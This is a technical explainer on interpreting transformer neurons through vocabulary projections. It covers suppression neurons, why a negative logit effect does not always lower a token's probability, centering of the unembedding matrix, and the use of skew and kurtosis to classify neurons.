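# Suppression neurons and negative logit effects in vocabulary projections of language models

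## How a neuron's output weights are projected onto the vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design, and much of each layer consists of simple units called neurons. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of such a network compute, has a method for examining a neuron that takes little computation. Researchers multiply the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for words. This gives one number for every entry in the model's vocabulary, positive if the neuron raises the entry's score and negative if it lowers it. In a suppression neuron, a small set of related entries, such as numbers that look like years, has strongly negative values,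 and nearly all other entries have values close to zero.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so for some years much of the field preferred sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activity as a large set of rarely active features. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as these features, and used them to trace how a model produces an output. The title of a 2025 paper states a similar conclusion: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

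### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A word with a space in front and the same word without one are different tokens in this vocabulary.

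The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each input token. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

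Attention layers move information between token positions. They alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately and contain the neurons. Many papers call MLP layers "feed-forward" layers.

### The two sides of a neuron

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of an MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

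Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step. $W_{in}$ has one row for each neuron, $W_{out}$ has one column for each neuron, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's value separately. In GPT-2 it is the GeLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero.

The same formula, neuron by neuron, is a plain sum:

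$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{out}^{j} + b_{out}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(w_{in}^{j}\cdot x + b_{in}^{j})$$

The number $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. The input weights $w_{in}$ determine when the neuron fires and how strongly. The output weights $w_{out}$ are a direction that is the same for every text. The layer multiplies this direction by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so it contains 98,304 pairs of input and output weights.

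Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared this arrangement to a memory in which the input weights are keys that match patterns in the text and the output weights are the values stored under them. Some papers therefore call a neuron's output weights "value vectors".

### From the stream to probabilities

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. It does this with the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token. The dot product of a token's row with the final stream is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

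$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

Because the stream is a sum and multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, the logits are a sum as well. Take one neuron with activation $a$ and let $r$ stand for everything else in the final stream. Then

$$W_U(r + a\,w_{out}) = W_U r + a\,(W_U w_{out})$$

The product $W_U w_{out}$ is the neuron's vocabulary projection. It has one entry per token and depends only on the model's weights, so computing it doesn't require running the model. Some studies instead use cosine similarities, which divide out the lengths of the vectors. This preserves every sign but can reorder the tokens somewhat. When the model runs, the neuron's effect on the logits is $W_U w_{out}$ multiplied by the neuron's activation.

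For example, a toy model with three dimensions and five tokens might have a neuron whose output weights are (1, −2, 1). The unembedding row for "cat" is (1, 0, 0), so the projection's value for "cat" is 1·1 + 0·(−2) + 0·1 = 1. The row for "1984" is (0, 2, −1), so its value is 0·1 + 2·(−2) + (−1)·1 = −5. The residual stream without this neuron's contribution is (1, 1, 0), and the neuron fires with an activation of 0.5.

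| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Projection | Logit without neuron | Logit effect | Logit with neuron | Probability without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 12% → 43% |
| the | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12% → 26% |
| dog | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 12% → 16% |
| 1970 | (0, 2, 0) | −4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 32% → 10% |
| 1984 | (0, 2, −1) | −5 | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 32% → 6% |

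With an activation of 1, every logit effect would be twice as large, and with an activation of 0 the neuron would change nothing. A negative activation would reverse the sign of every effect, which matters little for GPT-2 but a lot for the gated neurons of newer models. In the table, the probability of "dog" rises even though its logit falls, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the logits of the two years fall much further.

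The toy example omits the normalization that real models apply to the stream just before unembedding it. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, ignore this step, arguing that normalization changes the size of an update but not its direction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested its effect by projecting every output vector of GPT-2 with and without normalization and comparing the thirty highest tokens. The overlap averaged 64.5%, against roughly 0% when they compared the real vectors with random ones. This is enough to tell what sort of token a neuron favours, but it is weaker support for claims that depend on the exact order of the list.

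### Where the method came from

The idea of unembedding something other than the final residual stream goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). In it, nostalgebraist multiplied the residual stream from intermediate layers of GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had ended there. This "logit lens" often gave sensible guesses well before the last layer, though it often gave nonsense at very early layers. For example, after the fragment "aut" in "autoregressive", it gave "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and the correct "oregressive" only at later ones.

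A network could rotate its internal vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, so the logit lens was not guaranteed to produce readable output. nostalgebraist suggested that transformers stay readable because each layer only adds to its input, which tends to keep all layers in the same coordinates, and because training penalizes large weights and so favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only part of what is going on in the model.

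In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues applied the projection to weights instead of the residual stream. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and noted the top token. Then they found the training passage that activated the neuron most and checked whether its next word was that token. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 on, the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The match was far stronger for some neurons. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the fifty passages that activated it most, such as one ending in "owing in large". They call the assumption that all layers share one space naive, and suggest that the lower layers may not work in the coordinates of the output.

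A vocabulary projection captures only the neuron's direct effect on the output and omits whatever later layers compute from the neuron's contribution. It is therefore most reliable in late layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens, which also skips later layers, systematically favours certain tokens until the very end of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

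### Reading from the top

The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues made projection a standard tool and established the practice of reading the projected token list from the highest score down. They split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, which is the token's entry in the projection, and a dynamic coefficient, which is the activation. Graduate students examined the thirty highest-scoring tokens for each of 280 neurons, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia model, and marked any pattern that covered at least four tokens. In GPT-2, they could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, such as drinks, units of measurement or relative pronouns, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

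In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues studied how a token becomes the top prediction. They ran 2,000 examples through a 24-layer GPT-2 and, in each layer, picked the ten neurons with the largest contribution. They compared two kinds of event: a layer moves the model's final prediction into first place, or a layer displaces the token currently in first place. For each event, they recorded the ten neurons' effects on that token's logit.

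| Event in GPT-2 | Highest effect | Mean effect | Lowest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rises to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A few neurons strongly promoted the winning tokens. The losing tokens had a mean score near zero, which suggested that other tokens had overtaken them and that nothing had pushed them down directly. The paper therefore concluded, as its title states, that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, with elimination playing little part.

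The right-hand column of the table fits that conclusion less well, because even the winning tokens received downward pushes of four or five logits, which are not small. The paper also reports that the pattern changes in the last two layers of GPT-2, where some of the dominant neurons strongly lower the leading candidate's logit. It traces the extreme effects to about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons and describes those in the upper layers as promoting rare tokens. But that description is based on the tokens at the top of these neurons' lists, so it doesn't show which tokens the same neurons lower.

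The annotation task also missed patterns at the bottom of the list. A student who read the toy neuron above from the top would have found "cat" and "the", seen no pattern and moved on before reaching the two years at the bottom, which are the neuron's only notable feature. Dar and colleagues, who extended projection from MLP output weights to all of a transformer's weights, also kept only the highest-scoring tokens, because nobody can read through a sorted list of 50,000. Yet one of their results hints that the lowest-scoring tokens can be meaningful too. When they trained GPT-2 further on film reviews and projected the change in its weights, words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence" ranked highest for the change "or its negation". Negating a vector reverses its list, so the top tokens for the negation are the bottom tokens for the change itself. This is only a hint, because the result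 held for weights that take input from the stream and not for MLP output weights.

Later work also examined the lowest values in the projection. Gurnee and colleagues found enough suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 to amend the promotion claim for late layers, and by 2026 the usual definition covered both ends of the projection. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes the lowest values to mark the tokens that a neuron most strongly suppresses. The word "suppresses" needs some care, since "dog" in the toy case had a negative value and became more likely. The lowest thirty tokens also don't show how the rest of the values are distributed. One neuron may have a dozen extreme values and fifty thousand close to zero, while another slightly lowers the logits of half the vocabulary.

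## When a negative logit effect lowers a token's probability

In the toy example, the neuron lowered the logit of "dog", but "dog" still became more likely. The change in a token's probability also depends on how the neuron changes the other tokens' logits and on how likely those tokens were before it fired.

### Adding a constant to every logit

Suppose a neuron adds the same number $c$ to every logit. The factor $e^c$ then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

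$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_i$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every token's probability unchanged. *AutoTool* (2025) proves in an appendix that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by such a constant.

The zero point of the logit scale is therefore arbitrary. The toy neuron's effects were +0.5, 0, −0.5, −2 and −2.5. Adding 2.5 to each gives 3, 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. A neuron with these effects would lower no logit, but it would produce exactly the same probabilities.

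The difference between a neuron's effects on two tokens' logits determines how it changes the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the context. The logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ equals $z_i - z_j$, so a neuron that lowers $z_i$ by 2 more than $z_j$ divides $p_i/p_j$ by $e^2$, about 7.4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that copy internal values from one run of a model into another. They trust the difference between two logits more than any other measure of the output, partly because it doesn't change when a component adds the same amount to both.

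This invariance fails in models that use soft-capping, which passes each logit through the function $s\tanh(z/s)$ to keep it between $-s$ and $s$. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every logit before this step changes the capped logits by different amounts. With a cap of 30, for instance, logits of 10 and 20 come out 7.8 apart. If a neuron first adds 10 to both, they come out 5.4 apart, and the probabilities change.

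### The mean that a token's effect has to exceed

Let $d_i$ be a neuron's logit effect on token $i$, and let $p_i$ be the token's probability without the neuron. The probability with the neuron is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{d_i}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{d_k}}$$

When the effects are small, $e^{d}$ is close to $1+d$. The numerator becomes $p_i(1+d_i)$ and the denominator becomes $1+\bar d$, where $\bar d = \sum_k p_k d_k$ is the mean effect with each token weighted by its probability. Dividing, and dropping products of small numbers, leaves

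$$p_i' - p_i \approx p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

A token's probability rises if its effect $d_i$ is above the probability-weighted mean $\bar d$ and falls if it is below, whether $d_i$ is positive or negative. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen language, sums this formula over that language's tokens to estimate how their total probability changes. The sum implies that the total probability of any group of tokens rises if the group's probability-weighted average effect exceeds $\bar d$.

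The approximation is poor when effects reach several logits, as real ones can. Under the exact formula, $p_i'$ exceeds $p_i$ only when $d_i$ is greater than $\log\sum_k p_k e^{d_k}$. This threshold is never below the weighted mean $\bar d$, because the exponential function is convex. A token whose effect is below the mean therefore loses probability however large the effects are, while a token slightly above the mean may gain probability when the effects are small and lose it when they are large.

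*DeltaTrace* (2026) derives an exact version that keeps the simple form. It replaces the weight $p_i$ with the logarithmic mean of the old and new probabilities:

$$p_i' - p_i = \ell_i\left(d_i - \frac{\sum_k \ell_k d_k}{\sum_k \ell_k}\right), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{p_i' - p_i}{\log p_i' - \log p_i}$$

The derivation was for the softmax inside attention layers, but the same algebra applies to the output softmax. The resulting formula is less useful for prediction than the approximation, because computing its weights requires the new probabilities.

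The choice between logits and probabilities also matters in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their influence on a generated token's logit, and again by their influence on its probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between the logit ranking and a ranking based on the logarithm of the probability was 0.57.

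### One neuron in two contexts

A neuron might lower the logits of three year tokens by different amounts and leave the logit of "the" unchanged. In one context, the preceding text makes a year almost certain to come next. In another, "the" is the likely next token.

| Token | Logit effect | First context: before → after | Second context: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −1 | 60% → 80% | 10% → 4% |
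| 1984 | −2 | 30% → 15% | 4% → 0.6% |
| 1850 | −3 | 9% → 2% | 1% → 0.06% |
| the | 0 | 1% → 4% | 85% → 95% |

The weighted mean effect in the first context is 0.60·(−1) + 0.30·(−2) + 0.09·(−3) + 0.01·0 = −1.47. The effect on "1999" is −1, which is above this mean, so the probability of "1999" rises. Its main competitors were other years, and the neuron lowered their logits more. In the second context, "the" has most of the weight and the mean is only −0.21, so the same effect of −1 is well below the mean and the probability of "1999" falls.

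The total probability of the three years falls in both contexts, from 99% to 96% in the first and from 15% to 5% in the second. Describing this neuron as one that suppresses years would be accurate for the group in both contexts but wrong for "1999" in the first.

The weighted mean and the exact threshold both always lie between the lowest and highest effects. In the table, "The" has the highest effect, so it gains probability in every context, and "1850" has the lowest, so it always loses probability. Whether a token with an effect between these two gains or loses probability depends on the context.

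Whether the token's probability rises or falls also depends on how strongly the neuron fires. The table assumes an activation of 1. As the activation grows in the first context, probability moves towards the tokens with the highest projection values, and the average projection value, weighted by the current probabilities, rises from −1.47 towards 0. It passes −1 at an activation of about 1.75, where "1999" peaks at 84%. At an activation of 5, "1999" has fallen to 29% and "the" is at 71%, so the sign of the change has reversed with the text and the weights held fixed.

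Steering adds a fixed direction to a language model's internal vector at a chosen strength. A neuron that fires does much the same thing with its output weights. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that, as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls, except that the tokens the direction favours most keep rising and those it favours least keep falling. The paper reports the same pattern in tests on eleven models. Those tests mostly steered a middle layer, so the results also include the effects of later layers, but the probability of words related to the target concept still typically rose and then fell.

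### Centering the unembedding

Researchers can remove the arbitrary constant from a projection before they read it. Gurnee and colleagues do this by centering the unembedding matrix: they average its rows over all tokens and subtract the average row, $\bar u$, from each. If $u_i$ is the row for token $i$, its projection value becomes

$$(u_i - \bar u)\cdot w_{out} = u_i\cdot w_{out} - \bar u\cdot w_{out}$$

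Centering subtracts the same term from every token's logit, so it doesn't change the model's probabilities. After centering, zero represents the neuron's average effect over the vocabulary, and a negative value means that the neuron's effect on a token's logit is below that average. This is true for every neuron, so their signs can be compared. Without centering, one neuron's values could all be far below zero because of a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

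For the toy neuron, the average projection value is −1.8. After centering, the five values are 2.8 for "cat", 1.8 for "the", 0.8 for "dog", −2.2 for "1970" and −3.2 for "1984". The value for "dog" is now positive, which matches its rise in probability.

Centering is a default setting in TransformerLens, the software that Gurnee and colleagues used. The documentation for *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains that centering makes researchers less likely to be misled by components "that just add something to every logit". The library can also load a model without centering, so two people can get opposite signs for the same neuron and token without either having made a mistake. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that centering a model's log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centering its logits, so centering discards nothing that anyone could detect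 in the output.

Still, centering subtracts a mean that counts every token equally, while the mean in the probability formula weights each token by its probability in the current context. Because those probabilities change with the context, no fixed subtraction can match the formula's mean in every text. The effects in the two-context example average −1.5, so centering turns them into 0.5 for "1999", −0.5 for "1984", −1.5 for "1850" and 1.5 for "the". The positive sign for "1999" is right in the first context but wrong in the second, where the token's probability falls from 10% to 4%. The uncentered effect of −1 has the wrong sign in the first context and the right one in the second.

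In a real vocabulary, centering often barely changes a suppression neuron's logit effects. If a neuron lowers the logits of 350 year tokens by 3 and leaves the rest of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens unchanged, the plain average is about −0.02, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. But when year tokens have nearly all the probability in a text, the probability-weighted mean is close to −3.

The two means can also differ systematically, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare but common tokens get most of the probability. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that a few dimensions of the final internal vector have extreme values for most inputs and, in most of the eight models they studied, favour frequent tokens. When they set all but 36 of Pythia-12B's 5,120 dimensions to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of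 50,000 passages. Tokens' unembedding values in these dimensions tend to vary with how common the tokens are. A neuron that writes to such a dimension would therefore move common and rare tokens by different amounts, and centering can't remove that difference.

A token suppressed by a neuron must lose probability if its logit effect is below $\log q$, where $q$ is the total probability of the tokens whose logits the neuron does not lower. Those tokens alone contribute at least $q$ to the sum $\sum_k p_k e^{d_k}$, so the exact threshold is at least $\log q$. If the suppressed tokens hold 5% of the probability, $\log q = \log 0.95$ is about −0.05, and practically all of them lose probability. If they hold half, an effect below −0.7 is enough. If they hold 99%, as in the first context above, only an effect below −4.6 guarantees a loss.

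### Raw effects and cosine similarities

The dot product behind each projection value has three factors:

$$u_i\cdot w_{out} = \|u_i\|\,\|w_{out}\|\cos\theta_i$$

Here $\|u_i\|$ is the length of the token's unembedding vector, $\|w_{out}\|$ is the length of the neuron's output weights, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. A cosine similarity keeps only $\cos\theta_i$. Dropping $\|w_{out}\|$ rescales all of a neuron's values equally, which makes neurons with large and small weights easier to compare, but dropping $\|u_i\|$ changes the relative size of the values.

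Suppose a neuron's output weights have length 5. One token has a cosine of −0.3 and a vector of length 1, and another has a cosine of −0.2 and a vector of length 3. The raw values are −1.5 and −3, so the neuron lowers the second token's logit twice as much even though its weights point less directly away from that token. Softmax works on the logits, so any calculation of probabilities needs the raw values. Adding the same offset to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but converting to cosines divides that offset by a different length for each token and makes it unequal. Centering therefore has to come before computing the cosines.

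Gurnee and colleagues present individual neurons using their raw logit effects but compute layer-by-layer statistics from cosines. They also describe suppression neurons as lowering the probability of a group of tokens, which is a stronger claim than either measure supports without a context.

Raw values also have a weakness, because a token with an unusually long vector can appear at the extremes of many neurons' lists. Avrahamy and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for directions that strongly affect only a few tokens. The extremely long vectors of "glitch tokens", which a model saw too rarely in training to learn properly, repeatedly skewed the search toward those tokens, so the researchers had to exclude them.

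### Why raising and lowering differ

If a neuron adds $d$ to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies that token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^d$. An effect of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, and an effect of −5 divides them by the same number. The resulting change in probability depends on the token's initial probability.

| Probability before | After an effect of +5 | After an effect of −5 |
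|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.00007% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.007% |
| 60% | 99.6% | 1% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 40% |

Raising a token's probability from 1% to 60% takes 59 percentage points from the rest of the vocabulary. Lowering it from 1% adds less than one point to the other tokens combined, however negative the logit effect. If the token starts at 60%, a logit effect of −5 lowers it to 1% and multiplies the probability of every other token by about 2.5.

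The formula is symmetric, since raising a token's logit has the same effect as lowering all its competitors' logits by the same amount. The asymmetry comes from the size of the vocabulary, because at most one token can have more than half of the probability and almost all of the tens of thousands of others have probabilities close to zero. Raising a token's logit achieves little when the token is already near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, calculates that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a logit effect of +2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability.

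The same limit applies to a group of tokens. A neuron that lowers the logit of every year token by 5 can shift at most their total probability to other tokens, and in most sentences that total is very small. A large negative projection therefore matters for the output only where the model was already likely to produce one of the suppressed tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. But in these contexts the weighted mean of the logit effects can also be strongly negative, so a neuron that noticeably lowers the group's total probability may raise the probability of some tokens in the group.

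## What variance, skew and kurtosis say about a projection

The shape of a neuron's projection depends only on the weights, although whether the neuron lowers a token's probability also depends on the text. One projection may have a few extreme values and many near zero, while another has two large, separate groups of values. Even GPT-2 medium has too many neurons for anyone to look at every histogram, so researchers compute a few statistics for each neuron and use them to sort the neurons into types.

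### Three statistics over the vocabulary

Let $v_1,\dots,v_N$ be a neuron's projection values for the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, and let $\mu$ be their mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root $\sigma$ is the standard deviation:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (v_i-\mu)^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{v_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The standardized value $z_i$ gives a token's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Skew and kurtosis are the averages of its third and fourth powers:

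$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^4$$

Skew uses the cube of each token's deviation from the mean, which keeps the sign, so it is positive when the longer tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which removes the sign and gives extreme values much more weight. A token one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, while a token ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. Each token counts once, however rarely it occurs in text.

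A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Many authors subtract this 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, or simply "kurtosis". Avrahamy and colleagues subtract it, while Gurnee and colleagues give 3 as the Gaussian value. The kurtosis function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, subtracts 3 by default. A reported cutoff of 10 can therefore mean 10 or 13 on the unsubtracted scale. The difference is negligible for values in the hundreds but not for moderate ones.

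Adding a constant to every projection value changes none of the three statistics, so centering the unembedding matrix doesn't affect them as long as they are computed from raw values. Doubling the neuron's output weights quadruples the variance but leaves skew and kurtosis unchanged. So a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens by 5 can have the same skew and kurtosis as one that lowers them by 0.005, which is too small to matter. Reversing the sign of every value reverses the sign of the skew but leaves variance and kurtosis unchanged.

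The distribution of cosine similarities can have a different shape from that of the raw values, because cosines leave out the lengths of the tokens' unembedding vectors. Suppose a neuron's cosines follow a Gaussian around zero, and half of the tokens, chosen at random, have vectors twice as long as the rest. The raw values then have an excess kurtosis of about 1.1, compared with zero for the cosines, even though the neuron doesn't single out any group of tokens.

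### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to define three types of neuron:

| Type | Effect on the vocabulary | Statistical signature |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Strongly raises a small related set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression neuron | Strongly lowers a small related set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew |
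| Partition neuron | Raises one large group and lowers another | High variance |

One of their suppression neurons lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One of their partition neurons raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same definitions of prediction and suppression neurons to eleven models.

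These signatures only help pick out neurons to examine further. High kurtosis shows that some values are extreme, but the tokens with those values may be unrelated. High variance is even weaker evidence, because a neuron with large output weights has high raw variance even if its projection is Gaussian. Using cosines removes the effect of the weights' size, but a large spread of cosines doesn't have to come from two groups of tokens.

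The definitions allow a neuron to have both high variance and high kurtosis. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore had to choose its kurtosis cutoff so that no neuron counted as both a partition neuron and one of the other types. In its preliminary experiments, kurtosis and the absolute value of skew were highly correlated, so it selected prediction and suppression neurons by kurtosis alone and used skew only to help tell them apart.

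### How the types lie on one scale

An idealized neuron shows how the types are related. Suppose it raises a share $q$ of the vocabulary by a fixed amount $h$ relative to the rest, so that its projection has only two values. The mean lies $qh$ above the lower value. The raised tokens are therefore $(1-q)h$ above the mean and the others are $qh$ below it. Averaging the squares gives

$$\sigma^2 = q(1-q)^2h^2 + (1-q)q^2h^2 = q(1-q)h^2$$

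The averages of the third and fourth powers are $q(1-q)(1-2q)h^3$ and $q(1-q)\left[1-3q(1-q)\right]h^4$. Dividing them by $\sigma^3$ and $\sigma^4$ removes $h$:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}-6$$

A small $q$ gives a prediction neuron, an even split gives a partition neuron, and a $q$ near 1 gives a suppression neuron. The last case counts as suppression because raising 99% of the vocabulary by 3 logits is equivalent to lowering the other 1% by 3.

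Real groups of tokens fall at very different points on this scale. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, counted several such groups in GPT-2's vocabulary. Putting their counts into the formulas gives the following values for neurons that raise or lower exactly one group:

| Idealized neuron | Share raised, $q$ | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 529 punctuation tokens | 1.1% | 9.6 | 90 |
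| Raises 1,691 all-digit tokens | 3.4% | 5.2 | 25 |
| Raises tokens without an initial space | 34% | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Splits the vocabulary evenly | 50% | 0 | −2 |
| Raises tokens with an initial space | 66% | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Lowers 1,691 all-digit tokens | 96.6% | −5.2 | 25 |
| Lowers 529 punctuation tokens | 98.9% | −9.6 | 90 |

Excess kurtosis is negative when $q$ is between about 21% and 79%, and positive outside that range. Variance is greatest at an even split. For the same $h$, a neuron that splits the vocabulary in half has 36 times the variance of one that moves 350 tokens out of 50,000, so a search for high variance tends to find partition neurons.

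The toy neuron with five tokens has a skew of only −0.2 and an excess kurtosis of −1.6, which puts it close to a partition neuron. This is because the two tokens it strongly lowers make up 40% of its vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the same two tokens would be rare outliers.

Bloom and Lin found intermediate shapes when they projected the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. The features they call suppression features had negative skew, like the suppression neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, but their kurtosis was low. Bloom and Lin weren't sure that a clear boundary separated these from partition features. The two-value formula gives a similar combination for a feature that lowers a fifth of the vocabulary, with a skew of −1.5 and an excess kurtosis of only 0.25. The types differ by degree, so the number of neurons of each type depends on the study's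 cutoffs.

For any distribution, kurtosis is at least the square of the skew plus 1. The proof treats $z$ and $z^2$ as two variables. Since $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, its covariance with $z^2$ equals the skew, and the variance of $z^2$ is the kurtosis minus 1. A squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so

$$\text{skew}^2 \le \text{kurtosis} - 1$$

The two-value neuron meets this bound exactly. A neuron with a skew of −3 must have a kurtosis of at least 10, or an excess kurtosis of at least 7. This helps explain why the two statistics go together in practice, but a symmetric distribution can have any amount of kurtosis with no skew.

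### Adding noise to the idealized shapes

In real projections, the tokens outside the special group don't all have the same value. A more realistic model has 50,000 tokens, most of which (the "bulk") follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rest are outliers at fixed distances from the centre of the bulk. The last row below has no outliers, and its vocabulary consists of two equally large Gaussian groups whose centres are 4 apart.

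| Projection | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bulk only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 tokens at −10 | 1.7 | −3.0 | 22 |
| 350 tokens at −6 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 token at −33 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 23 |
| 175 tokens at −10, 175 at +10 | 1.7 | 0 | 22 |
| 350 tokens at −10, 100 at +20 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 61 |
| Two Gaussian halves, 4 apart | 5.0 | 0 | −1.3 |

Without noise, lowering 350 tokens would give an excess kurtosis of 138. With the tokens at −10, noise reduces this to 22. The 350 tokens are 0.7% of the vocabulary but contribute about 96% of the fourth-power sum. Moving them from −10 to −6 cuts the excess kurtosis to 4.6, so a search with an excess kurtosis cutoff of 10 would miss the neuron. The group would still be easy to see in a histogram, because 50,000 Gaussian values would almost never include one that low.

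Kurtosis also doesn't measure how many tokens are extreme. One token at −33 gives about the same value as 350 tokens at −10, so glitch tokens can produce high kurtosis without any coherent group. Skew is a useful clue because it is much weaker for the single token, but it is better to count the tokens beyond, say, five standard deviations.

A projection with high kurtosis has heavy tails, but it need not have the sharp peak that Avrahamy and colleagues also attribute to it. Westfall (2014) argues in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that kurtosis measures almost nothing about the peak and can be interpreted unambiguously only in terms of how extreme the tails are. Values within one standard deviation of the mean each contribute at most 1 to the fourth-power sum, so their arrangement hardly affects a large kurtosis.

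For the same reason, negative excess kurtosis doesn't prove that a neuron splits the vocabulary into two groups. The two Gaussian halves in the table give −1.3, but values spread evenly over a single interval give −1.2. To distinguish them, a researcher has to look at the histogram, preferably with separate colours for the suspected groups. Gurnee and colleagues plotted their partition neuron this way, showing tokens that begin with a space separately from the others.

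### Neurons with two extreme tails

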